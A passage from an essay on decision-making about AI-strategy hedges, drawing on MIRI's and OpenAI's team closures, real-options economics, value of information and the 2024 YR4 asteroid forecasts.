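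OpenAI's rebuild time should be counted from the spring of 2024, because for most of the three and a half years between the closure and the new group, the company did not want a robotics team. Two years later Sam Altman, the chief executive, was still advertising for people in hardware, systems, operations and machine learning, according to Ticong (2026), in *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI's Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push*. Some of that hiring was probably meant to expand the team beyond what the old group had been.

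It is also doubtful whether OpenAI restored the old group. The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* reports Altman's statement that the present team grew out of a research programme on simulating the world, and it is unclear what became of the 2024 recruits. The 2024 group had also planned to use a different method, building on large language models that take in images and data from robots as well as text. OpenAI may have lost little by letting the old skills go, because it came back to a different problem. Since it chose when to return, nobody can say whether it would have met a deadline.

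### MIRI and the work that would come too late

MIRI gave up most of its technical research because it expected the work to fail in the time available. It had spent most of its history on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend for them. In 2017 it began an engineering-heavy research programme, and in December 2020 its leaders wrote that the programme had largely failed. According to MIRI (2024), it first cut its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned towards public communication and governance in 2023. It published the new strategy in early January 2024.

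MIRI (2024) gave two reasons in that strategy. It thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed before smarter-than-human AI arrived, and after the release of ChatGPT it found the public and politicians readier to listen than it had expected. A, the loss that its research could avert, had therefore fallen, while C had risen because its staff had a better use for their time. MIRI did not think the danger had become less likely. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and that it should turn towards technical work in support of regulation.

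MIRI kept its Agent Foundations team through the first cuts. The team studied what it is to be a rational agent and when such an agent can be trusted to keep its goals. MIRI held it at the same size through 2021 and 2022 without trying to expand it. In its newsletter of 14 June 2024, MIRI announced that the team would leave at the end of the month because its two original sponsors no longer expected significant results in time. The leadership had considered giving the researchers a legal and administrative home while outside donors paid for their work. This would have been cheap and close to mothballing the team, but the leadership decided that a clean separation made more sense.

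Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that discussions about the decision, and later the search for jobs and grants, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. A month after leaving, he had neither a job nor a grant. A hedge can thus begin to decay while its managers are still debating whether to keep it. The shift also took work at MIRI itself, and a member of its communications team wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that this work was a large part of why 2024 looked quiet from outside. The people and money that a planner frees by dropping a hedge take time to become useful elsewhere, so she saves less than C in the first year.

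MIRI had also worried that the donors who supported its research would not pay for advocacy. Its December 2025 fundraiser brought in $3.4 million against a target of $6 million, and 195 of the roughly 350 donors were new. Gifts of $10 million and $2.9 million in early 2026 then helped triple its reserves, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). MIRI evidently found money for its new work, but these figures don't show whether the old donors would return if it wanted to rebuild its research department.

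The theorists did regroup, though not at MIRI. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announced in 2026 that he, Abram Demski, Scott Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni would continue the work at Resolution, a new alignment nonprofit. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* shows that Resolution is well funded. The gap lasted about two years. Demski had planned to keep working on the subject during that time, and the group could build on more than a decade of published theory. Rebuilding with the same grant would have been much slower if the researchers had left for unrelated careers.

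Their return does not show that MIRI was wrong to let them go. Gillen's own view is close to MIRI's. He thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and he ranks efforts to delay it above technical safety research in general.

Two cases are very weak evidence about rebuild times. OpenAI and Resolution both had a lot of money and could hire people who had stayed in the field. Groups that disappear for good seldom announce it, so the cases we can find are biased towards hedges that were easy to restore. Two years is a reasonable first guess for a small research team, but a planner should check how her answer changes if it actually takes six months or six years.

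### Paying for a small core

If rebuilding takes two years and the average warning is one year, the break-even credence is 5.7%, hardly more than if the planner could never rebuild. She could also mothball the hedge by keeping a small core. Suppose this costs 0.2 for the period and cuts the rebuild time from two years to six months and the restart cost from 2 to 1. Her expected costs are then 1 for keeping the full hedge, 0.2 + 8.5p for mothballing it and 17.6p for ending it.

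| Credence | Keep | Mothball | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 15% | 1 | 1.47 | 2.63 |

Mothballing is the cheapest choice between 2.2% and 9.4%. Without that option, she would have to switch from a full hedge to none at 5.7%, and would pay more than necessary throughout that range.

In the example, the core removes 52% of the expected loss that the planner would face if she ended the hedge and the scenario happened, so it is worth considering only if it costs less than 52% as much as the full hedge. If it costs more, either keeping the full hedge or ending it is always at least as good. For other hedges too, a core has to remove a larger share of the loss than its share of the running cost.

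Economists have studied a similar choice for firms that can run a plant, mothball it or abandon it. Guerra, Kort and colleagues (2018), in *Hysteresis due to irreversible exit*, found that mothballing is worthwhile only when the trend in prices and the uncertainty about them are large enough. A firm that expects its market to stay as bad as it is has no reason to pay for upkeep. They also found that a firm running at a loss may do best to wait, then close for good if the price falls and mothball if it rises. A higher price improves the prospect of reopening, which can justify the cost of upkeep. A research core likewise suits a scenario whose probability could climb quickly, and is probably a waste for one whose probability will be much the same in ten years.

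The core should preserve whatever decays fastest, which usually means keeping people who can still teach the subject, plus somebody to watch for the first signs that the hedge is needed again. At the end of 2025 MIRI was still supporting a small amount of in-house alignment research, and a spring 2026 copy of its staff page, kept by Longterm Wiki, lists two people under "Research". A core that small needs occasional testing, for example by sending it a few newcomers for a summer and seeing whether they learn the subject.

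### Does AI labour speed up the rebuild?

By 2026, AI systems could do some of the work for which a new research team would otherwise need trained engineers. PostTrainBench measures how well they can improve a freely available language model by training it further. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9% in September 2025, and the best system scored 23.2% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. By August, a system called Locus, built on Claude Opus 5, had reached 44.7%. Given more computing power, Locus also trained models that together beat the human developers' released version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. If this carries over to safety research, the engineering part of a rebuild could shrink from months to weeks.

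The other parts may not shrink nearly as much. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports an argument by Kapoor and colleagues that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what AI does in practice, because they favour tasks with exact specifications and automatic marking. As a messier test, the researchers had an agent build an iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. This cost about $1,000 in total, but development took only 45 minutes and $25. Reviving a hedge could easily be as uneven, with the software ready in an afternoon while the director is still looking for someone the ministry trusts.

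It is harder to say how fast theoretical work could be rebuilt. Resolution is investing heavily in automation and expects theory to help, because a proof gives researchers a strong check on an AI system's output. Gillen says the chance to speed up research with AI was one reason for joining, but that it isn't clear how much AI will help. When MIRI let the theorists go, one commenter on its newsletter at first feared that the field would be unready if AI became able to accelerate such work. After talking with the team, the commenter decided the team would be better off in its own organisation.

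Faster rebuilding makes it safer to drop a hedge only if warning times don't shrink by the same proportion or more. If warning times are exponentially distributed, u depends only on the ratio of the rebuild time to the average warning time. If AI cuts a two-year rebuild to six months and warnings still average a year, u falls from 0.86 to 0.39 and the break-even credence rises from 5.7% to 11%. If the average warning also falls to three months, u stays at 0.86 and the break-even credence stays at 5.7%.

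The planner can even end up worse off. Suppose AI makes the technical half of the two-year rebuild ten times faster, but the other half, hiring and winning trust, takes as long as before. The rebuild then takes 1.1 years. If AI has also halved the average warning to six months, u rises slightly, to 0.89, and the break-even credence falls to 5.6%.

How much the warning time shrinks depends on the scenario. AI labour that helps a safety team catch up with a new kind of AI would also help that AI's developers, so for that hedge the rebuild time and the warning time could well shrink together. A pause depends more on politicians, and AI research assistants do little to speed up a parliament. But political warning can be very short for other reasons. MIRI's strategy raises the possibility that a major AI disaster could alarm policymakers, and argues for laying the groundwork beforehand. AI could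 speed up the drafting in such a crisis, but it probably wouldn't make a minister trust the person who brings the draft any sooner.

AI labour may also make the hedge cheaper to run. If C halves while the rebuild shrinks from two years to six months, the break-even credence is 5.5%, close to its starting value. But C includes the value of the best other use of the resources, which AI is likely to make more productive too, so halving the budget would not necessarily halve C.

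A planner who is relying on a fast rebuild can test that assumption before she disbands the old team. She could ask two capable people from outside the hedge to reproduce one of its results, with whatever AI help they like, and time them. If they need eight months, she has learned more about her own R than she could from a benchmark score, and she can still keep the team.

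## Why should a hedge be dropped at a lower probability than the one that justified starting it?

A planner can regret dropping a hedge even if the scenario never happens. Her credence may fall below the break-even value one year and rise above it the next, and each restart costs her K. She should therefore accept a small expected loss before dropping a hedge, and start one only when the expected gain is clear. Economists call the gap between the starting and dropping probabilities hysteresis.

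Suppose two funders each give a scenario a 4.5% chance, just under the 5% break-even credence of the running example. One already pays for a team and the other has none. Keeping the team loses the first funder 0.1 per period on average, which may be worth accepting to avoid having to rebuild it later. The second funder would be wrong to set up a team. When a hedge is expensive to restart, "Would we start this today if we weren't already running it?" is a poor test of whether to stop it, though managers often use that test when reviewing a budget.

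### Dixit's model of entry and exit

Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, worked out how large the gap should be for a firm whose selling price fluctuates. In his central case, the firm makes one unit a year at a running cost of 1. The price has no trend and a volatility of 10%, so it typically moves by about a tenth in a year. Starting production costs 4, which the firm can't recover. Stopping is free, but restarting costs another 4. The interest rate is 2.5%.

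If the price never changed, the firm would enter at any price above 1.1, which covers the running cost and the interest of 0.1 on the entry cost. Once in business, it would leave at any price below 1. But when the price fluctuates, an idle firm that enters at 1.12 may soon regret it, and it would give up only a small profit by waiting. An active firm that leaves at 0.95 saves 0.05 a year but may soon have to spend 4 to return. Dixit therefore treats an idle firm as holding an option to enter and an active firm as holding an option to leave.

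Let G(P) be how much more an active firm is worth than an idle one when the price is P. In the central case, the solution is

G(P) = (P − 1)/0.025 + 7.68P^(−1.79) − 6.36P^(2.79).

The first term is the value of producing forever at the current price. The second adds the value of the right to leave, which is worth most when the price is low. The third subtracts the value of the idle firm's right to enter, which an active firm has already used.

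The firm should enter when being active is worth 4 more than being idle, because entry costs 4, and leave when being active is worth nothing extra. The curve of this extra value against price must also be flat at the entry and exit prices, or the firm could do better by changing one of them slightly. These conditions give an entry price of 1.4667 and an exit price of 0.7657. So the firm should wait until the price is 33% above its full cost of 1.1, and then keep producing until the price is about 23% below its running cost. At a price of 1, where it makes neither a profit nor a loss, being active is still worth 1.32 more than being idle.

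Even a much smaller entry cost produces a sizeable gap. If entry costs only 0.4, the firm should enter when the price is 15% above full cost and leave when it is 13% below running cost. Real firms seem similarly patient. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observes that they wait for prices well above average cost before investing, and may then absorb operating losses for long periods before leaving.

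This can also hold when the price tends to return to a normal level instead of wandering without limit. *Optimal Two-Mode Switching with Setup Costs for a Controlled Ornstein–Uhlenbeck Process* (2026) studies a quantity that behaves this way and again finds a range where doing nothing is best. Postponing a switch can be right even when switching immediately and permanently would be profitable.

### From prices to credences

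For a hedge, the price corresponds to pA, the average loss it averts per period, and the running cost corresponds to C. With a break-even credence of 5%, Dixit's triggers correspond to starting the hedge at 7.3% and stopping it at 3.8%. The table also shows the result for a restart cost of 2, as in the running example, with the same interest rate and volatility.

| Cost of starting or restarting | Start when pA rises above | Stop when pA falls below | Starting credence | Stopping credence |
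|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 1.17 | 0.87 | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.80 | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 1.47 | 0.77 | 7.3% | 3.8% |

Starting a hedge may cost more than restarting it, for example because the first team left good notes. The starting credence depends mainly on the cost of starting and the stopping credence on the cost of restarting, so the planner shouldn't assume that the two costs are equal.

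These percentages are only an illustration. They assume, for instance, that a 5% credence typically moves by half a percentage point in a year, and many people's views on AI change much faster than that. Doubling the volatility to 20% changes the bottom row to 8.9% and 3.3%. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, finds for a broad class of random processes that the gap tends to widen as sunk costs rise, but that the direction of volatility's effect depends on the process.

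A credence also can't rise above 100%, whereas a price has no ceiling. For a hedge with a break-even credence of 70%, Dixit's ratio would put the starting credence at 103%. The ceiling matters little at around 5%, but a credence must also be consistent with the credences the planner expects to hold later, and prices need not follow such a rule. A planner who sees a 60% chance that her credence will later be 7.3% or more should already hold a credence of at least 4.4%. If her credence is 2%, she can't consistently give more than a 27% chance to its ever reaching 7.3%. This is a check on the claim that a neglected scenario is bound to come back into favour.

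Credences also tend to move in jumps. *When and what to learn in a changing world* (2025) models someone who pays for information about changing conditions, and finds that their beliefs may shift rarely and suddenly. A planner like this may never see her credence drift down through 3.8%, because it could stay at 4% for three years and then jump to 15% or fall to almost nothing in a week.

For her, it is simpler to ask how likely she is to want the hedge back. Let q be the chance that, if she dropped it now, she would choose to restart it next period. Keeping it for one more period is worthwhile if

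qK > C − pA.

At a credence of 4%, the hedge loses 0.2 per period, so with a restart cost of 2 she should keep it if q is above 10%. At 3% it loses 0.4, and q would have to be above 20%. (This slightly understates the case for keeping it, because some good news would justify continuing a hedge without justifying a restart.)

The deadline makes the largest difference, because a hedge is useful only until the scenario happens or can no longer happen, whereas Dixit's firm can go on forever. In the last period, keeping the hedge can't save the cost of a later restart, so the option to wait is worth nothing and the stopping credence returns to 5%. The starting credence rises as the deadline approaches, because the hedge has less time to earn back its starting cost. If the credence is steady and n periods remain, a hedge that costs 2 to start is worthwhile only above 5% + 10%/n, ignoring interest.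 That is 6% with ten periods left and 15% with one. A planner who expects transformative AI within two years should therefore be much readier to drop a losing hedge than one who expects it in twenty, even if they agree on the scenario's probability.

There is also a range in which it is best to change nothing when the model tracks beliefs rather than prices. *Acquisition of Project-Specific Assets with Bayesian Updating* (2019) models someone who revises the probability that a project is good as evidence comes in, and the best policy again has two thresholds. In *Switching Cost Models as Hypothesis Tests*, Cohen, Henckel and colleagues (2018) consider a person who acts on an estimate and pays a fixed cost each time she changes it. When that cost is small, she should keep her estimate until the latest evidence differs from it by more than a certain margin. The margin is proportional to the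 uncertainty in the estimate and to the fourth root of the cost, so four times as much evidence halves the margin and a cost sixteen times as large only doubles it.

This result applies best to the size of a hedge. If every revision unsettles the staff, a funder who set a budget using a credence of 5% shouldn't change it when her credence rises to 5.3%. Cohen and colleagues show that her best rule is equivalent to a standard statistical test, in which she changes the budget only when the evidence is strong enough to reject the 5% figure.

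### Past spending and future restart costs

The lower threshold is justified by the cost of building the team again, which the funder can still avoid. The money she has already spent on building it is gone whether or not she keeps the team, so it should not affect her decision. Continuing because of that spending would be the sunk-cost fallacy. If one foundation spent £10 million on a laboratory and another inherited an identical one for nothing, they should close their laboratories at the same point, provided they have the same credence and face the same restart cost.

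O'Brien and Folta (2009), in *Sunk costs, uncertainty and market exit*, tested whether companies behave as Dixit's theory predicts. In 167,795 yearly records of business units from 1985 to 2003, they found 4,038 exits from an industry, or about 2.4% a year. They measured uncertainty by the volatility of share prices in the industry. They had no direct measure of sunk costs, so they assumed these were high when the industry was research-intensive, when the unit spent more on research than its rivals, and when the company had no closely related business.

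When sunk costs were high, moving from low to high uncertainty cut the predicted chance of exit by about 93%. Uncertainty didn't discourage exit when sunk costs were low, and may have slightly encouraged it. O'Brien and Folta argue that managers looking for an excuse to keep a failing business could cite uncertainty in any industry, so the sunk cost fallacy alone would not explain why uncertainty discouraged exit only where returning would be expensive.

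This is good evidence that companies act as if they were thinking about re-entry, but it doesn't show that staying made them richer. Managers in research-heavy industries may also be more attached to their projects, which could be another reason they stay. Business schools are right to teach students to ignore sunk costs, contrary to what O'Brien and Folta suggest, but students should also count the future cost of re-entry.

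Their example of Intel shows that a company can spend heavily on a business and still keep most of what the spending created when it leaves. Intel had built its name on memory chips, but it left the main market for them in 1985. It could move its manufacturing skills and researchers to microprocessors, a closely related business, and it later became a leading maker of another type of memory chip. An AI safety group that moves its theorists to a neighbouring problem can likewise drop a hedge sooner than one that makes them redundant.

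The restart cost also limits how long it is reasonable to keep a losing hedge. As O'Brien and Folta note, the option to stay can't be worth more than the cost of re-entry. If a hedge loses 0.4 per period and restarting it would cost 2, five more periods of losses would equal the cost of a restart. A planner who expects her credence to stay at 3% for that long should drop the hedge now, if she could rebuild it before she needed it. Her past losses don't count towards the five periods, since they are sunk too.

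### Quasi-option value

Some hedges can't be restarted at any price, perhaps because the only people who understood the subject have retired. For such cases, environmental economists use the concept of quasi-option value, the extra value of putting off an irreversible step while one can still learn. Arrow and Fisher introduced it in 1974, and Henry published a similar analysis that year. The typical example is a forest that its owner could clear for farmland. The owner knows roughly what the crops would earn but not what the forest is worth, and can clear the forest later but can't restore it once it is cleared.

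In AI strategy, closing an irreplaceable team is like clearing the forest. Suppose the team costs 1 a year, could be useful only this year or next, and would avert a loss of 20 if needed. The planner thinks there is a 4% chance it will be needed this year. At the end of the year she will learn something that is equally likely to raise her estimate for next year to 8% or lower it to zero.

If she closes the team now, she gains and loses nothing. If she keeps it, she loses 0.2 on average in the first year. In the second year, she will keep it if the news is good, for an expected gain of 0.6, and close it if the news is bad. The second year is therefore worth 0.3 on average, so keeping the team for now is 0.1 better than closing it. If no news were coming, her credence would still be 4% next year, and she should close the team now.

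Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. The quasi-option value is the average of the best results she can get when she decides after the news, minus the best average result she can get when she decides before it:

E[max(keep, close)] − max(E[keep], E[close]).

Here, E is the average over the possible news, and the formula gives 0.3 − 0 = 0.3. The result can never be negative, because she can always ignore what she learns.

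A positive quasi-option value doesn't by itself justify keeping the hedge, because it leaves out the cost of waiting. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) distinguishes the quasi-option value, which is the value of learning given that the asset has been preserved, from the net value of preserving the asset when one expects to learn, which includes that cost. The table compares the two values for the team at two starting credences. In both rows, the news will either double the credence or reduce it to zero.

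| Credence this year | Expected loss from keeping the team this year | Value of learning, if she keeps it | Net value of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3% | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

At 3% she could still learn something by keeping the team, but learning it would cost four times what it is worth, so she should close the team. Keeping and closing it are equally good at 3.75%. That is close to the 3.8% from Dixit's model, but only by coincidence, because the assumptions are different. Traeger shows that quasi-option value can differ from the option value in investment theory, although Fisher had argued that they were the same. They can differ because investment theory counts only the net gain from waiting and sets it to zero when waiting isn't worthwhile.

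The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* adds that there is no quasi-option value if nobody can learn anything by waiting. "We might need this one day" is therefore an incomplete argument for keeping a hedge. Anyone defending the hedge should also be able to say what the planner might learn, and by when.

The OECD guide also warns against treating quasi-option value as an additional benefit. Someone who has compared closing now with deciding next year has already included it, and would count it twice by adding 0.3 to the result. The guide cites a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but that this mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forest was worth to people in other countries. Few other studies have measured the effect. For an AI hedge, too, a better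 estimate of the loss averted may change the decision more than adjusting for option value.

### When the hedge is the irreversible step

Money and working years committed to a hedge also can't be recovered. Traeger gives an example that fits the decision to start one. An investor can pay 1 for a project that will return either 2 or 0, with equal probability. Investing now gains nothing on average. An investor who waits one period to learn the return pays only in the good case and gains 0.5 on average, slightly less after discounting. If the good case returns 4, investing now gains 1 on average and waiting gains 1.5 before discounting. The investor should still wait unless money next period is worth less than two-thirds as much as money today.

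Pindyck (2005), in *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust*, argues that investors give up the chance to wait when they invest, and that this loss is as real as the money spent. A planner also loses the chance to wait when she renews a hedge on terms she can't get out of.

Now suppose the two-year team's members will stay only if they get a two-year contract, but a new team could be in place next year for a restart cost of 0.2. At a credence of 6%, the contract would gain 0.4 on average. But if the planner lets the team go and waits, she has an even chance of learning that her credence should be 12%. A new team would then gain her 1.4 in the second year, less the 0.2 restart cost, so waiting is worth 0.6 on average and she should let the team go. The stopping credence in this case is 7%, well above the simple break-even value of 5%.

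Irreversibility thus lowers the stopping credence when the planner can renew a hedge a year at a time but can't easily rebuild it, and raises it when renewal means a long commitment and rebuilding is easy. A funder who is unsure about a hedge might therefore try to negotiate a shorter contract before deciding whether to end the hedge, though good researchers may not accept one.

Climate policy involves the same conflict. The OECD guide points out that money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, but the warming that happens while governments wait for better science can't be reversed either. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reports that waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping points favour early action. It also reports that in realistic models the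 irreversible damage to the climate usually matters more than the irrecoverable spending. That finding is specific to the climate, and an AI planner has to make a new comparison for each hedge.

Calling a loss irreversible does little to settle whether to drop a hedge, because every loss is irreversible in the sense that time runs only one way (Sunstein, 2008, *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*). A planner can't recover a year of salaries or a year in which nobody worked on the scenario. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a post from the Effective Altruism Forum, treats reversibility as a matter of degree and notes that delay can mean missing an important opportunity. The planner can compare how reversible the choices are by estimating how much money and time it would take to undo each one.

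She should also check that she would use the option the hedge gives her. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms adopt AI, cites a 2004 argument by Adner and Levinthal that a series of decisions counts as a real option only if the holder has a credible right to act later, a limit on possible losses, and a meaningful decision still to make. A hedge fails the last condition if its managers would renew it whatever they learned. A lower stopping credence makes sense only for managers who are prepared to stop, so these managers may still be right to keep the hedge, but only if its credence is above the ordinary break-even value.

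## When should the decision wait for more evidence?

A planner who is willing to drop a hedge may still want to wait if she expects to learn something soon. Whether she should depends on the value of information, which is how much better she can expect to do by deciding after she sees the evidence rather than before. She can work out this value before she knows what the evidence will show. Quasi-option value applies the same idea to steps she can't undo.

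### The value of perfect information

Suppose someone could tell the planner for certain whether the scenario will happen, early enough for her to prepare after hearing the answer. If she has to decide without this help, she will choose the cheaper of keeping the hedge, which costs C, and dropping it, which costs pA on average. If she can ask first, she will pay C only when the scenario is coming, so her average cost is pC. The answer is therefore worth

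min(C, pA) − pC.

With C at 1 and A at 20, the answer is worth 0.19 at a credence of 1%, 0.95 at 5% and 0.80 at 20%. At 1% she would otherwise drop the hedge, and the answer lets her keep it in the rare case where dropping it would be a serious mistake. At 20% she would otherwise keep it, and the answer lets her avoid the upkeep in the four cases out of five where she doesn't need it.

Evidence is thus worth most at the break-even credence of 5%, where keeping and dropping the hedge do equally well on average. If she kept it, she would waste the upkeep 19 times out of 20, and if she dropped it, she would lose 20 instead of 1 in the remaining case. Either way, knowing the answer would have saved her 0.95 on average. *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* also finds that, under quite general conditions, information is worth most to someone who is indifferent between the options,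 and less as her preference for one of them grows.

The formula also limits what she should spend on evidence. In this example, evidence is worth at most 0.95, so she should never spend a full period's upkeep to find out whether she needs the hedge for that period. An answer that would come too late for her to prepare is worth nothing, even if it is certain.

### A test that is sometimes wrong

Real evidence is less reliable. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, which deals with health models, has a separate term for the benefit of collecting a particular set of data, the expected value of sample information. A test might, for example, give a positive result in 80% of cases where the scenario is coming and 20% of cases where it isn't.

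If 1,000 planners each have a credence of 10% and are right on average, the scenario happens to 100 of them. The test gives a positive result to 80 of those 100 and to 180 of the other 900. The remaining 740 planners get a negative result, and the scenario happens to 20 of them, or 2.7%. That is below 5%, so they drop the hedge. The 260 planners with positive results keep it, which costs 260, and the 20 misses cost 400, for a total of 660. Without the test, all 1,000 would have kept the hedge at a cost of 1,000, so the test is worth 0.34 to each planner.

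If the planner's credence starts at 30%, a negative result lowers it to 9.7%. She has learned a good deal, but her credence is still above the 5% threshold, so she keeps the hedge whatever the test shows.

| Credence before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result | Value of the test | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 0.3% | 0 | 0.19 |
| 5% | 17.4% | 1.3% | 0.57 | 0.95 |
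| 10% | 30.8% | 2.7% | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 50% | 5.9% | 0 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 63.2% | 9.7% | 0 | 0.70 |

The test is useful only for credences between about 1.3% and 17.4%. Outside that range, she should decide now, because the result could not change her decision. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove more generally that information has positive value if and only if it might make a choice that is best today no longer the best.

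The rule applies to everything she will learn before the decision, taken together. If the planner at 30% could run two such tests with independent errors, two negative results would lower her credence to 2.6%, and she would drop the hedge. The pair is worth 0.22 to her, although either test alone is worth nothing. The rule is also less strict when she is choosing the size of a hedge. De Lara and Gossner show that when the best choice changes smoothly with a person's beliefs, even a small shift in belief has some value, though that value grows only with the square of the shift.

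The same evidence can be worth having for one person but not for another. Richardson examined five-day forecasts of rain for the northern hemisphere in the winter of 2001–02. Users with a break-even probability of about 30% could get up to 40% of the benefit of perfect forecasts. Those whose break-even probability was below 20% or above 60% would have done just as well without the forecasts. He also shows that a yes-or-no forecast can provide at most a share of the perfect benefit equal to its hit rate minus its false-alarm rate. For the test above, that maximum is 60%, and a planner at the break-even credence gets exactly this share, 0.57 out of 0.95.

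### What waiting costs

*A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, which concerns chemical toxicity tests, counts delay as a cost because collecting information postpones the decision. For a hedge, the cost of delay is the upkeep the planner pays until the result arrives.

Suppose a planner has a credence of 4% and a hedge that she would need only at the end of the period and could not rebuild. Dropping it now has an expected cost of 0.8. If she could run the test immediately, her expected cost would be 0.38. If the result is a quarter of the period away, upkeep until then comes to 0.25 and her expected cost is 0.58, so she should still wait. If the result is due halfway through, her expected cost is 0.77, and waiting is only slightly better than dropping the hedge now. If it is due much later than that, she should not wait.

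A planner whose credence is 10% would keep the hedge without further evidence, so waiting for the test adds nothing to her spending. But halfway through the period, she has already spent half of what a negative test result could have saved. The break-even credence for the remaining half is only 2.5%, and a negative result would leave her at 2.7%, so she would keep the hedge whatever the result. The test's value therefore falls from 0.34 at the start of the period to zero by the middle.

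### An asteroid with a timetable

Sometimes planners know when the evidence will come. On 27 December 2024, astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 40 to 90 metres wide that had a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. An impact could have severely damaged the region it struck. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) is a worldwide group of observers, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) prepares international responses to asteroid threats. The table combines the probabilities in IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) and NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) with two from SMPAG.

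| Date in 2025 | Chance of hitting the Earth |
|---|---|
| 27 January | 1.2% |
| 31 January | 1.3% |
| 5 February | 1.6% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 23 February | 0.004% |

The European Space Agency's (ESA's) own estimates peaked at 2.8%, according to its *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025).

The probability rose because astronomers were narrowing the range of places where the asteroid could be on that day, and the Earth, still inside that range, took up a growing share of it. Further observations then moved the range away from the Earth, and the probability fell sharply. ESA had explained before the peak that an impact probability often rises before dropping to zero. Even so, it would have been wrong to treat 3.1% as zero in advance. If the estimate was sound, about one such alarm in 32 would end with an impact,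 and nobody could yet tell whether this one would.

On 5 February SMPAG decided that it was premature to recommend specific space missions. It would reconsider in late April or early May, when the asteroid was due to fade from view, or sooner if the threat changed. Waiting was a good decision because observations in the meantime could settle whether a mission was necessary, and three months was a small part of the nearly eight years available. If the probability had still been a few per cent in May, the case for waiting would have been much weaker, because telescopes on the ground would not see the asteroid again until 2028, when about two-fifths of the remaining time would have gone.

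Astronomers also went looking for evidence. Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues (2026), in *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, describe how they remeasured early images and found another taken two days before the discovery. A full moon stopped new observations from 9 to 15 February, and afterwards only larger telescopes could see the asteroid well enough. IAWN helped their operators avoid duplicating work while keeping enough overlap for independent checks. Astronomers had also asked for time on the James Webb Space Telescope while an impact with the Earth was still possible, in case the ground-based observations were not enough.

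That telescope later ruled out an impact with the Moon, which the asteroid still had a 4% chance of hitting when it faded from view. Most people assumed nobody would see it again until 2028, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*, but a team of astronomers found two brief opportunities to observe it in February 2026. From the new images, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) calculated in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* that it would miss the Moon's centre by about 22,900 km, give or take 800 km. Their answer came two years before the asteroid could next be observed from the ground. A planner who is told that the evidence will arrive in 2028 should ask whether anyone could get it sooner.

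### Evidence about AI

AI strategists have no such timetable, and Ord expects the uncertainty about arrival dates to last until the events happen. Astronomers can use each good measurement of an asteroid's position to improve their forecast for 2032 because they know the laws that govern its orbit. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI progress, and well-informed people who have watched the same systems improve still give arrival dates 15 years apart.

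Ord is right that planners can't wait for certainty, but they don't always need it. At a credence of 10%, the imperfect test was worth having even though it left plenty of uncertainty, because one of its results would have changed the decision. A planner should therefore look for evidence that could move her credence past the break-even value.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for informative signs of this kind. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) which events would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response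 would be ineffectual. It scored 6.3% of the maximum possible value of information. The best of the popular questions they took from forecasting websites scored 0.28%.

Eight people made these estimates, often quickly and about very small probabilities, which are hard to forecast accurately. The scores also measure changes in belief about extinction over most of a century, while a planner with one hedge needs to know about a narrower scenario over a few years. If she is close to the break-even credence, a modest change in her estimate may be enough to change her decision. Evidence about AI may therefore still be useful to her despite the low scores. But the scores do suggest that she shouldn't expect one event to settle the large questions, and that following whatever questions appear on forecasting websites is a poor way to learn what she needs.

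### Hedges that produce the evidence

Estimates of an asteroid's orbit improve whether or not anyone is designing a mission to deflect it, but some hedges produce the evidence themselves. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call the two cases independent and dependent learning. Their example of dependent learning is an oil company that must drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field off California is worth developing. They point out that when people can learn only by acting, the case for taking some action is stronger.

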